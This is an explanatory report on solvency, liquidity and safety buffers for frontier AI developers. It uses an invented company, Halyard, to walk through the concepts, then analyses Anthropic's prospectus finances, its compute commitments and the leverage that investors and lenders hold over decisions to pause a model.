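# Financial resilience and solvency buffers for frontier AI developers

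## What are solvency, liquidity and a financial buffer?

Financial resilience is a company's ability to take a large loss, or a sudden shortage of cash, and keep operating. Regulators require it of banks, and check for it, because a bank's failure hurts people well beyond its shareholders. Nobody makes comparable checks on frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies make very large commitments to buy computing power years before they know what they will earn, and most of their customers can leave when they like. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, owes much of its cloud bill however little capacity it uses, while its contracts often let customers cut back or quit with limited or no notice.

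Money bears on safety in several ways, and they call for different kinds of money. Seeing why takes a little accounting.

### A small developer's accounts

Halyard is an invented developer with a few hundred staff. Its balance sheet lists what it owns on a given day (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities). The difference is equity, which belongs to the shareholders. Equity, also called capital here, is what shareholders paid in, plus past profits the company kept, minus past losses.

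| $ million | 1 January | 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 600 | 300 |
| Owed by customers | 100 | 100 |
| Servers | 700 | 600 |
| **Total assets** | **1,400** | **1,000** |
| Bank loan | 500 | 500 |
| Unpaid supplier bills | 100 | 100 |
| **Total liabilities** | **600** | **600** |
| **Equity (capital)** | **800** | **400** |

During the year, Halyard receives $800 million from customers. It pays $500 million for the computing used to train and test new models, $200 million for the computing used to answer customers' requests, $300 million for staff and $100 million for everything else, a total of $1,100 million. Its cash burn, the amount by which payments exceed receipts, is therefore $300 million a year, or $25 million a month. Its runway, the time its remaining cash would last at that rate, falls from 24 months in January to 12 by December.

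Halyard's reported loss is $400 million, which is more than its burn because its servers lost $100 million in value as they aged. Accountants count that decline as a cost even though no cash left the company.

### Two ways to fail

A company is solvent if its assets are worth more than it owes. It is liquid if it has enough cash, or assets it can quickly sell for cash, to pay its bills as they fall due. A company can be either one without being the other.

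Suppose the $500 million loan falls due on 31 December and the bank declines to renew it. Halyard has $300 million in cash. Selling its servers would more than cover the gap, but finding a buyer at a fair price would take months. Halyard is solvent, with assets worth $400 million more than its debts, but it cannot repay the loan on time. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, calls a bank in this position "cash-flow insolvent".

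A rushed sale can then make Halyard insolvent in the other sense too. At 30 cents on the dollar, selling all its servers brings in $180 million, which leaves it $20 million short of repaying the loan. It then has no servers, and its total assets are $580 million against debts of $600 million. Coppola Comment's *Capital, liquidity and the countercyclical buffer, in plain English* (2015) points out that a bank run does not by itself make a bank insolvent, but selling assets at fire-sale prices to meet it can.

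Suppose instead that the loan on the same December balance sheet has three more years to run, and that a chipmaker releases a much better chip, which cuts the value of Halyard's servers from $600 million to $100 million. Assets fall to $500 million while liabilities stay at $600 million, so equity is minus $100 million and Halyard is "balance-sheet insolvent". Its cash is unchanged, though, so it can still pay salaries and its runway is still 12 months. Equity would also be minus $100 million if the servers kept their value but a court ordered Halyard to pay $500 million in damages in three years, because the damages would add to its liabilities.

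Each condition tends to lead to the other. As Farag and colleagues note, doubts about a bank's capital can lead creditors to withdraw their money, while raising cash quickly can cause losses that reduce the bank's capital. Halyard's lender would be unlikely to offer it another loan after learning what the servers are now worth.

### Why borrowed cash is not capital

Halyard could prepare for trouble by raising $300 million on 31 December, either by borrowing or by selling new shares. Its cash balance that day would be the same either way.

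| $ million | No new money | Borrows 300 | Sells 300 of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Runway, before any new interest | 12 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Equity | 400 | 400 | 700 |
| Equity after the servers lose 500 | −100 | −100 | 200 |

The loan doubles the runway but does not improve solvency, because each borrowed dollar adds a dollar of debt. Money raised by selling shares never has to be repaid, so it can absorb losses without leaving anyone unpaid. Anthropic chose a share sale in November 2026 that could raise about $68.5 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which relays a CNBC report. The same distinction matters for a developer's "liquidity", which may include credit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives a figure for Anthropic that includes an available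 credit line as well as cash and short-term investments. A credit line helps to pay bills, but any money drawn from it must be repaid.

Capital is a source of funds and sits on the same side of the balance sheet as debt. Farag and colleagues warn against the common phrase "holding" capital, which suggests money set aside. The company may have kept the funds as cash or spent them on servers or last year's training runs, so it can have plenty of capital and no cash.

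A buffer is capital or liquid assets beyond what a company needs for normal operation. In *Capital and (for a change) Liquidity Buffers*, a speech at the Bank of England, Saporta (2022) describes buffers as extra funds that banks can use in times of stress. The word "extra" matters for a company that plans to lose money, because the funds it needs to cover those planned losses are not a buffer. A bank that expects 5 of every 100 loans to fail can cover the expected loss by charging a little over 5% interest, which leaves its capital free for unexpected losses. Halyard's income does not cover its expected losses. If next year goes like this one, it will burn $300 million of cash and lose $400 million of equity, which is all it has of each in December. Halyard is therefore solvent and liquid, with a year of runway, but has no buffer.

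### What a developer pays for, and what it can stop paying

Computing is the largest cost. At Anthropic it made up more than half of operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Serving customers accounted for under a third of the first-half computing bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. After computing, the main costs are staff, marketing, and the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling the models.

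Some of these costs shrink quickly. Resellers' fees fall with sales, and a company can stop advertising within weeks. Cutting staff takes longer, requires severance pay, and loses people whom competitors are glad to hire. A manager can halt a training run in an afternoon, but the company must still pay for any chips it has already contracted for.

Safety research is easy to cut. The Indian Express article *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers. The article draws on Reuters' reading of Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document a company prepares for investors before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool, so it could move some from safety tests to a new product without renegotiating with a supplier.

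A compute commitment limits how much a developer can cut its costs when sales fall. Suppose Halyard's customers halve their spending, so its revenue drops to $400 million a year. If Halyard rents all its computing month by month, it can halve its serving capacity and stop four-fifths of its training, which saves $500 million a year. It then burns $200 million a year, and the $300 million it has in the bank lasts 18 months. If it has instead promised to pay for $600 million of its $700 million of yearly computing whether it uses it or not, it can save only $100 million a year. It then burns $600 million a year, and its cash lasts six months.

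Companies sign such contracts anyway because flexibility is expensive. Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, which it attributed mainly to charges for a donation program and short-term computing. It said short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some long contracts are also more flexible than others. By Tom's Hardware's reading, either side can end Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027, while Amazon and Google can collect their minimum payments regardless of use. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic could not cancel, or owed regardless of use, about 80% of an earlier,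 smaller total of commitments.

### What the balance sheet misses and what it exaggerates

If Halyard's contract runs for five years, Halyard has promised to pay $3 billion, five times its recorded liabilities. Signing the contract does not change its balance sheet, because accountants generally record a debt only once the other side has delivered something. Each year's $600 million enters the accounts as the supplier delivers the computing. An equipment lease also stays off the balance sheet until the equipment becomes available. The company then records a debt for the rent and an asset for the right to use the equipment.

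Obligations left off a company's balance sheet can be far larger than the amounts recorded on it. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic's total debt was $6.2 billion at the end of September 2026, while its purchase commitments and leases, including those it signed after that date, came to about $895.4 billion. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), much of the equipment is on other companies' balance sheets and was financed on the strength of Anthropic's promise to pay. The obligations are listed in a separate table, and even that may be incomplete. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) identifies a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments that the total leaves out because those arrangements don't fix a dollar amount.

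These commitments differ from ordinary debt because the company gets computing for its money, and it will want all of that computing if demand keeps growing. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Anthropic can pay easily if its exponential growth continues, but could struggle if growth slows. A buffer is meant for the slower-growth case, the only one in which the commitments do damage.

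Convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, distort the accounts in the opposite direction. Suppose an investor lends Halyard $100 million on 31 December, when investors value the company at $1 billion, with the right to take a tenth of the company instead of repayment. Six months later investors value the company at $5 billion, so that tenth is worth $500 million. If Halyard carries the note at its current value, its liability rises from $100 million to $500 million, and it reports a loss of $400 million even though no cash has left. Ignoring the half-year's trading, the loss reduces Halyard's equity from $400 million to zero. When the investor converts the note, the liability disappears and equity rises to $500 million.

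Most of Anthropic's reported loss arose this way. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, attribute $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 to convertible notes and similar instruments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi points out that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion over the same six months and argues that the notes should simply be treated as shares already. The loss is partly real, since existing shareholders gave away a slice of the company for much less than it turned out to be worth, but it doesn't show whether the company can pay its bills. A regulator who judged solvency by reported equity alone would worry about Halyard just when investors think most highly of it, and would overlook the $3 billion contract.

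### Three purposes of a buffer

A safety buffer might serve, first, to keep a developer in business through a bad stretch without cuts to its safety work. Halyard is locked into its computing contract, so six months at half its usual revenue would cost it $300 million. It would need liquidity, which a credit line could supply. It would also need to keep its safety team. If the team costs $60 million a year, dismissing it would make that $300 million last only about three weeks longer, but with the computing bill fixed, Halyard has little else to cut. The credit line would not help the victims of an accident, because every dollar Halyard draws adds a dollar to what it owes others.

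The second purpose is to pay for a pause, which is a halt to training or to the release of a model because it looks dangerous. A pause can cost far more than a slump. If Halyard withdrew its models from sale for six months, it would pay out about $500 million and take in nothing, so the $300 million that covered the slump would run out in the fourth month. The managers must also be willing to spend the money, and Saporta cites evidence that banks are reluctant to use their buffers even though the rules allow it. Any cash spent on a pause is no longer available for compensation afterwards.

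The third purpose of a buffer is to pay for harm done to others. The size of this buffer depends on the damage, not on Halyard's monthly bills. An accident that cost the public $5 billion would cause losses of more than twelve times Halyard's December equity. The money also has to be available after the accident, when customers may be leaving and lenders calling in their loans, so it would need to be held where Halyard's other creditors could not reach it, in a trust for claimants or with an insurer. Halyard could not then use it to pay salaries or computing bills during a slump or a pause.

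## How strong are the developers' finances in late 2026?

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and its November share sale raised roughly $105 billion more. Together, these sums would cover its current costs for more than three years even if it lost every customer, but only about a quarter of what it has committed to pay suppliers. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, and the other large American developers belong to companies that can fund AI from their other businesses.

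Some of the available figures are much more reliable than others. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, so the 2025 results are audited, but quarterly figures normally aren't. Press tallies and leaks are less reliable. Run-rate revenue, which headlines often quote, is a projection. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscription revenue, according to National Law Review.

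### Anthropic's revenue and costs

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025.

| $ billion, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
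| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Net loss | 14.4 | 66.3 | 23.3 |

The second- and third-quarter results are the company's own figures, as reported in *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Most figures in the first-quarter column are half-year totals minus second-quarter results.

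Anthropic's computing costs have fallen sharply relative to its revenue. Early in 2025 they were 251% of revenue, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The share fell to 48% by the second quarter of 2026, then rose again because demand exceeded the computing capacity Anthropic had booked. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it covered the shortfall with $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The third quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term computing costs are more likely to recur than that charge, since Anthropic expects to use more short-term computing in the near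 term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

Serving customers is already profitable for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running its models for customers, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and cloud resellers' fees. The second figure was 2 cents a year earlier. Research and training new models push the company into an operating loss.

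Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months was about $1.3 billion, which is small relative to its revenue of $33.2 billion. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software founder whom Observer interviewed, calculated that 4% more revenue or 7% less spending on computing would have eliminated the loss. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, told Yahoo Finance that Anthropic might return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses. That is plausible because Anthropic warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue it is meant to support.

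The revenue could also shrink quickly. Usage fees, which fall as soon as customers use less, made up 79% of it in the first nine months. About a quarter came from five unnamed customers, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), a Barron's article carried by Mint, reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. At the third-quarter revenue rate, fully enforcing those terms would cost Anthropic roughly $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

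### Why an $80.7 billion loss used so little cash

Anthropic had both its first operating profit and its largest net loss of the year in the second quarter, because the business was doing well. Investors valued the company more highly, which raised the recorded value of its convertible notes and produced a paper loss, as happened at the invented developer Halyard.

Anthropic's first-half loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from revaluing the notes and similar instruments, which added $72.4 billion. Parekh identifies another $8.8 billion of fair-value losses on agreements to issue notes. The operating loss was $693 million. Interest of more than $1 billion on Anthropic's cash slightly reduced the total.

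Operations generated $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. The revaluation used no cash, and the small operating loss includes non-cash costs such as shares given to staff. But operating cash flow excludes spending on equipment, so a developer can report a positive figure while its bank balance falls.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's book equity was negative at the end of June. Its accumulated deficit, the sum of all its past losses, was $132.9 billion, of which $113.2 billion came from revaluing convertible notes, according to thezvi. Converting the notes into shares restores the equity that these losses removed, so equity in June depended on how many notes had already converted. The November sale added so much share capital that negative equity is unlikely now.

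### The cash, before and after the share sale

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion ($112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments). The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by thezvi, concluded that the company had burned only $9.4 billion since its founding. That figure fairly reflects how little Anthropic has used, but most of the money was very new. Financing brought in $110.8 billion during the first half of 2026. Subtracting that and operating cash flow from the June total suggests that Anthropic began the year with less than $20 billion.

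Anthropic's cash and short-term investments barely changed over the summer and still totaled about $132 billion at the end of September. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), a summary of a Fortune article, puts total liquidity at $146.6 billion including bank credit lines. The difference matches a $15 billion credit facility Anthropic agreed with a group of banks in September. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* gives a lower figure of about $96 billion, taken from The Wall Street Journal, but that figure probably leaves out short-term investments.

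On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares. The company was selling 956 million of them, worth $79.4 billion before fees. Early press reports gave $68.5 billion, apparently because they used the smaller number of shares in the 10 November plan. Business partners including Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Adding both amounts to the September balance gives about $237 billion, before fees and anything spent since.

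A high share price is useful to a company mainly because it can sell more shares at that price. Anthropic's shares rose 34% on their first day, then fell below $83 within a week. Anthropic could still raise the same sum again at that price, but if a company needs a buffer because its growth has slowed, its shares will probably be worth much less.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's reported commitments grew from $518 billion in September to $900.9 billion on 10 November, but part of the increase came from a change in what people counted. The September figure came from a confidential draft and covered six partners. The public prospectus in October left the total blank, so the "$800 billion" in the headlines was a press estimate that mixed firm commitments with possible spending, as IBTimes UK points out. Anthropic first published its own total, $895.4 billion, on 2 November.

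Purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by September. Leases on equipment and buildings not yet in use rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion in the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026).

| Supplier | $ billion | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
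| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161 | Five-year leases | No, except after a default |
| Google (cloud) | 121 | July 2033 | No; it must pay for any shortfall |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, from 2027, on 90 days' notice |
| Amazon (cloud) | 110 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to 86 | 2033 and 2034 | Terms not reported |
| Microsoft (cloud) | 31 | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft leaves a material breach uncorrected |

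Most of the dates and cancellation terms come from the September draft, which CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) describes. The table gives the later, higher amounts for Google and SpaceX. The "up to" amounts may not count in full toward Anthropic's own total. At face value, the named deals come to about $630 billion, so a large remainder lies with other suppliers and in contracts that run as late as 2045.

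The Amazon contract is typical of the cloud deals. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion over ten years, and if it uses less, it pays Amazon the difference. Mint's *Explained* calls this a "true-up" provision. The main exception is the SpaceX deal, the one large contract that Anthropic could drop quickly in a slump. It accounts for no more than about an eighth of the total.

About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and roughly half of the total falls due by the end of 2030. If the payments between those dates are spread evenly, the yearly bill rises to about $116 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. The total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments, most of which would be for Google's chips.

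Suppliers might also fail to deliver. Anthropic warns in its filing that partners may be unable to raise the money to buy the chips it has ordered. Anthropic could then have smaller bills, but also less computing power than it needs for its planned growth.

### How long would the money last?

Anthropic's finances look strong or stretched depending on what its cash is compared with. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.52 billion (The National, *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO*, 2026), or about $5.8 billion a month.

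| | 30 September 2026 | After the November sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | $132 billion | about $237 billion |
| Months of present costs, with no revenue | 23 | 41 |
| Compared with payments due by September 2027 | 1.9 times | 3.4 times |
| Share of payments due by the end of 2030 | 29% | 53% |
| Share of all commitments | 15% | 26% |

Both measures are poor guides to financial strength. Counting how many months of current costs a developer's cash would cover ignores revenue, which makes Anthropic look weaker than it is, and ignores the contracts that will soon raise those costs. Dividing cash by all commitments also ignores revenue, and it treats a bill due in 2045 as if it were due now.

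By a rough calculation, Anthropic's money would last until the autumn of 2030 if its revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, it bought only the computing it has already contracted for, and its other cash costs stayed at about $5.6 billion a quarter. In the first year it would receive $68 billion and pay out about $93 billion, which would reduce its $237 billion to about $212 billion. After that, as its computing bills rose, it would spend roughly $70 billion a year more than it received. If revenue instead fell by half immediately, the money would last until about the middle of 2029. Leaving the SpaceX contract could make the money last a year or more longer in either case.

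So Anthropic could survive several years of stagnation without new investors, which few companies its age could do. But all of the $237 billion would go toward losses that were predictable from its existing contracts, so none of it would be a buffer.

Anthropic's commitments to suppliers look modest if its revenue keeps growing quickly. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) calculates that at 47% growth a quarter, revenue over the next four quarters would total about $200 billion, nearly three times what Anthropic owes suppliers in that period. Digitec does not expect growth to stay that high. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and a shortage of computing may explain some of the slowdown. The new contracts would help to relieve a shortage, but they would worsen Anthropic's finances if the cause is lower demand than it expected.

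### What lenders think

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. BBB− is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and anything below it is "junk". The smaller agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one notch below investment grade. The three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not published ratings by the time of the share sale. Bond-fund managers expect them to rate Anthropic in the double-B range, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026).

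KBRA's grade is limited evidence of Anthropic's financial strength. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reports that the grade applied to about $4.4 billion of junior debt and that KBRA had too little data to build a full financial model. It also reports that KBRA had not seen the details of an arrangement that lets Anthropic issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to pay for chip leases. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source for these claims.

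A company created for the purpose borrowed $34.5 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover part of the senior lenders' losses if Anthropic defaulted, but made no such promise to the junior lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* reports that one senior portion pays 5.75% and the junior portion 8.5%. Lenders therefore wanted almost three percentage points more to lend without Broadcom's promise and rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips. Part of that difference is the extra interest junior lenders normally receive because they are repaid last. Junior debt in Anthropic's financing deals has since traded at yields above 10%.

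These rates matter because Anthropic will probably borrow much more. It had only $6.2 billion of debt in June, all of it convertible notes held by Amazon, but it can issue another $77 billion of such notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Many insurers and pension funds are not allowed to buy junk bonds. An investment-grade rating would give Anthropic access to a US bond market of $8.6 trillion, compared with about $1.7 trillion for junk.

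Investors disagree about which credit rating the accounts deserve. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said that Anthropic has "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations", according to a news-agency report in The Business Times. He thought its current balance sheet would support an investment-grade rating, but that the decision would depend on how the agencies treated those obligations. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* cites a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which advise both Anthropic and OpenAI, were lobbying the agencies for investment-grade ratings. The article compares the situation with the years before 2008, when agencies gave high grades to mortgage investments that later collapsed.

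### OpenAI

OpenAI has confidentially filed for a share sale, but chief executive Sam Altman has said it will not happen in 2026. Investors now expect it in 2027. Until the company publishes its filing, outsiders cannot calculate its runway as they can Anthropic's. They also cannot check the projections of its cash burn and computing bills that reach the press through investors and unnamed sources.

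The most reliable figures are for 2025 and come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, most of which, as with Anthropic, came from outside its operations. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

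OpenAI lost about $1.60 on operations for every dollar of revenue that year. Anthropic lost a similar $1.67 per dollar, or about $7.7 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, excluding the revaluation of its notes. Six months later, Anthropic reported an operating profit. Year-old accounts are therefore a poor guide to a developer's present finances, and OpenAI's finances may have changed just as much, in either direction.

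OpenAI's computing plans are hard to compare with Anthropic's commitments. OpenAI's best-known project, Stargate, is a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, the cost of which it is expected to share with the investors SoftBank and MGX and the cloud company Oracle, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI's own share is therefore less than $500 billion, and a plan is easier to scale back than a contract. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell how much of Stargate OpenAI would have to pay for in a bad year.

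### Developers inside larger companies

xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX also loses money, but Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rate it investment grade, at Baa1 (equivalent to BBB+), BBB+ and BBB. GlobalCapital points out that it has $94 billion in cash against $66 billion of liabilities, and that it depends less on AI than Anthropic and OpenAI do. Lenders were still nervous. The price of SpaceX's first investment-grade bonds fell sharply as soon as trading began in June.

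SpaceX, xAI's parent, depends more on AI than its rocket business suggests. Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, under the contract that Anthropic can most easily leave. A slump in demand for AI could therefore reduce xAI's sales and SpaceX's income from Anthropic at the same time.

Google and Meta fund their models largely from advertising, and Google also draws on its cloud business. At the end of June, Anthropic held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI. But most of Anthropic's cash came from investors, while Google also has profits from businesses that existed long before chatbots.

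| | Liquid assets | Cash flow | Commitments | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $132 billion in September; about $237 billion after the share sale | +$3.9 billion from operations in the first half of 2026 | $900.9 billion, through 2045 | Company-stated; the $237 billion is a sum |
| OpenAI | Not public | Not public; operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 | Not public | Audited, but leaked |
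| SpaceX, including xAI | $94 billion in mid-2026 | Loss-making | $66 billion of recorded liabilities | Press report |
| Google | More than Anthropic's $131.7 billion in June | No separate figure for AI models | No separate figure for AI models | Press comparison |
| Meta | No separate figure for AI models | No separate figure for AI models | No separate figure for AI models | None |

Even the largest companies no longer pay for all of their AI expansion from profits. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The National reports that the big cloud companies paid for the first phase of construction from spare cash but have lately turned to selling debt and shares. Google could still support its AI work through a slump that would threaten an independent developer, though its shareholders might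 prefer that it spent less. Because Google does not publish separate accounts for its models, outsiders would find it hard to see where any cuts fell.

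## What power do investors, lenders and suppliers have over a developer?

Under the terms made public so far, no investor, lender or supplier can order OpenAI or Anthropic to release a model, but they can make it expensive to hold one back. Some can withhold money the developer was counting on. Others can demand early repayment, or collect payment for computing the developer no longer uses. A developer with years of cash can withstand this pressure, but one that must raise money next month probably can't.

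### Shares, notes, loans and leases

Shareholders who dislike a slowdown can vote for different directors, sell their shares or refuse to buy more. A company can design its shares to weaken shareholders' votes, but no share class can oblige them to buy more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic's Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, can never together carry more than 49.9% of the vote. Partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them.

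Private investors often negotiate more power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, holders of Anthropic's preferred shares elected one of its seven directors. Under an earlier version of the company's charter, some decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. The list of those decisions was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether it included pausing a model.

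Convertible notes become more burdensome as the developer weakens. Halyard's noteholder could choose between $100 million in cash and a tenth of the company. If Halyard withdraws a model and the company's value falls to $600 million, that tenth is worth $60 million. The noteholder will want the cash just when Halyard is short of it. Google has agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes and Broadcom $42 billion, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

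Loans often come with covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will run its finances. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can usually demand early repayment. Suppose Halyard's $500 million bank loan requires it to keep at least $200 million in cash. If Halyard withdraws its models from sale, its $300 million in cash will fall below that level in about five weeks. Without the covenant, the cash would last into the fourth month. The bank would probably negotiate rather than force Halyard into bankruptcy, but it could ask for a date when sales would resume.

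Breaking a covenant can also stop a developer from drawing on its credit line, so it may lose this source of cash during a pause. Investment-grade bonds usually have few financial covenants, while bank loans to weaker borrowers have more. Anthropic's credit rating therefore affects how much influence its lenders will have, as well as how much interest it pays.

The separate company that borrowed $34.5 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic has no say over what Anthropic trains on them. It collects rent even if the chips sit idle. Its lenders have power mainly after a missed payment, when they can normally take the chips back and rent them to someone else. Broadcom guaranteed part of the debt, so it has its own reason to want Anthropic to keep earning.

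### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and $35 billion later. According to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

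Amazon's regulatory filings, which GeekWire examined, confirm only half of that. A stock-market listing would oblige Amazon to buy the remaining shares, and so would a second event, which is redacted. That event could still be AGI, although Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took his remark as a sign that the event isn't AGI, but a deal could pay out at AGI without ending there.

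Either trigger would make a delay costly. Suppose OpenAI decides in 2027 that its next model is too dangerous to release, and the delay pushes its listing into 2029. Amazon's obligation ends on 31 December 2028, so OpenAI would lose the $35 billion unless it had already reached the undisclosed milestone or Amazon had chosen to invest anyway. The $35 billion is almost a third of the $110 billion OpenAI announced in that funding round. If the milestone is a level of capability, OpenAI would also have a direct financial reason to reach it quickly.

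Even a short delay to OpenAI's listing can delay Amazon's payment. The payment is due four weeks after OpenAI notifies Amazon that it has filed confidentially, or five business days after the filing becomes public, whichever is later. OpenAI has now filed confidentially, but Amazon need not pay until OpenAI publishes the prospectus.

Amazon may also buy the shares early. The filing gives the remaining investment as $34,999,999,447.98, which implies a fixed number of shares at a fixed price. Amazon would therefore want to buy early if OpenAI's value rose and wait if it fell, which is when OpenAI would most need the money.

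The agreement does give OpenAI some protection. Once a trigger occurs, OpenAI can ask a court to make Amazon pay, so Amazon can't refuse just because it dislikes a safety decision. But Amazon's obligation also ends if the companies' collaboration agreement ends, and neither company has published that agreement. OpenAI has promised to develop customized models for Amazon's products, and if a pause stopped it from delivering them, Amazon might have grounds to end the collaboration and keep its $35 billion.

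Other funders also pay in stages. SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to invest $30 billion in OpenAI in three installments, according to Reuters. Amazon committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of which depends on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1: Reconstructed From the Record*. A funder has little room to object to a pause if its installments have fixed dates, but much more if they depend on milestones, especially ones the developer can reach only by training or selling more.

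### A fixed bill or a 90-day exit

A take-or-pay contract requires the customer to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Anthropic's ten-year cloud contract with Amazon is take-or-pay, while its SpaceX contract has the 90-day exit clause.

Suppose Halyard stops training for a year but keeps serving customers, and none of them leave. It rents the $500 million of computing it uses for training from a single supplier.

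| $ million over the year | Take-or-pay | 90-day exit |
|---|---|---|
| Received from customers | 800 | 800 |
| Paid for training computing | 500 | 123 |
| All other payments | 600 | 600 |
| **Change in cash** | **−300** | **+77** |

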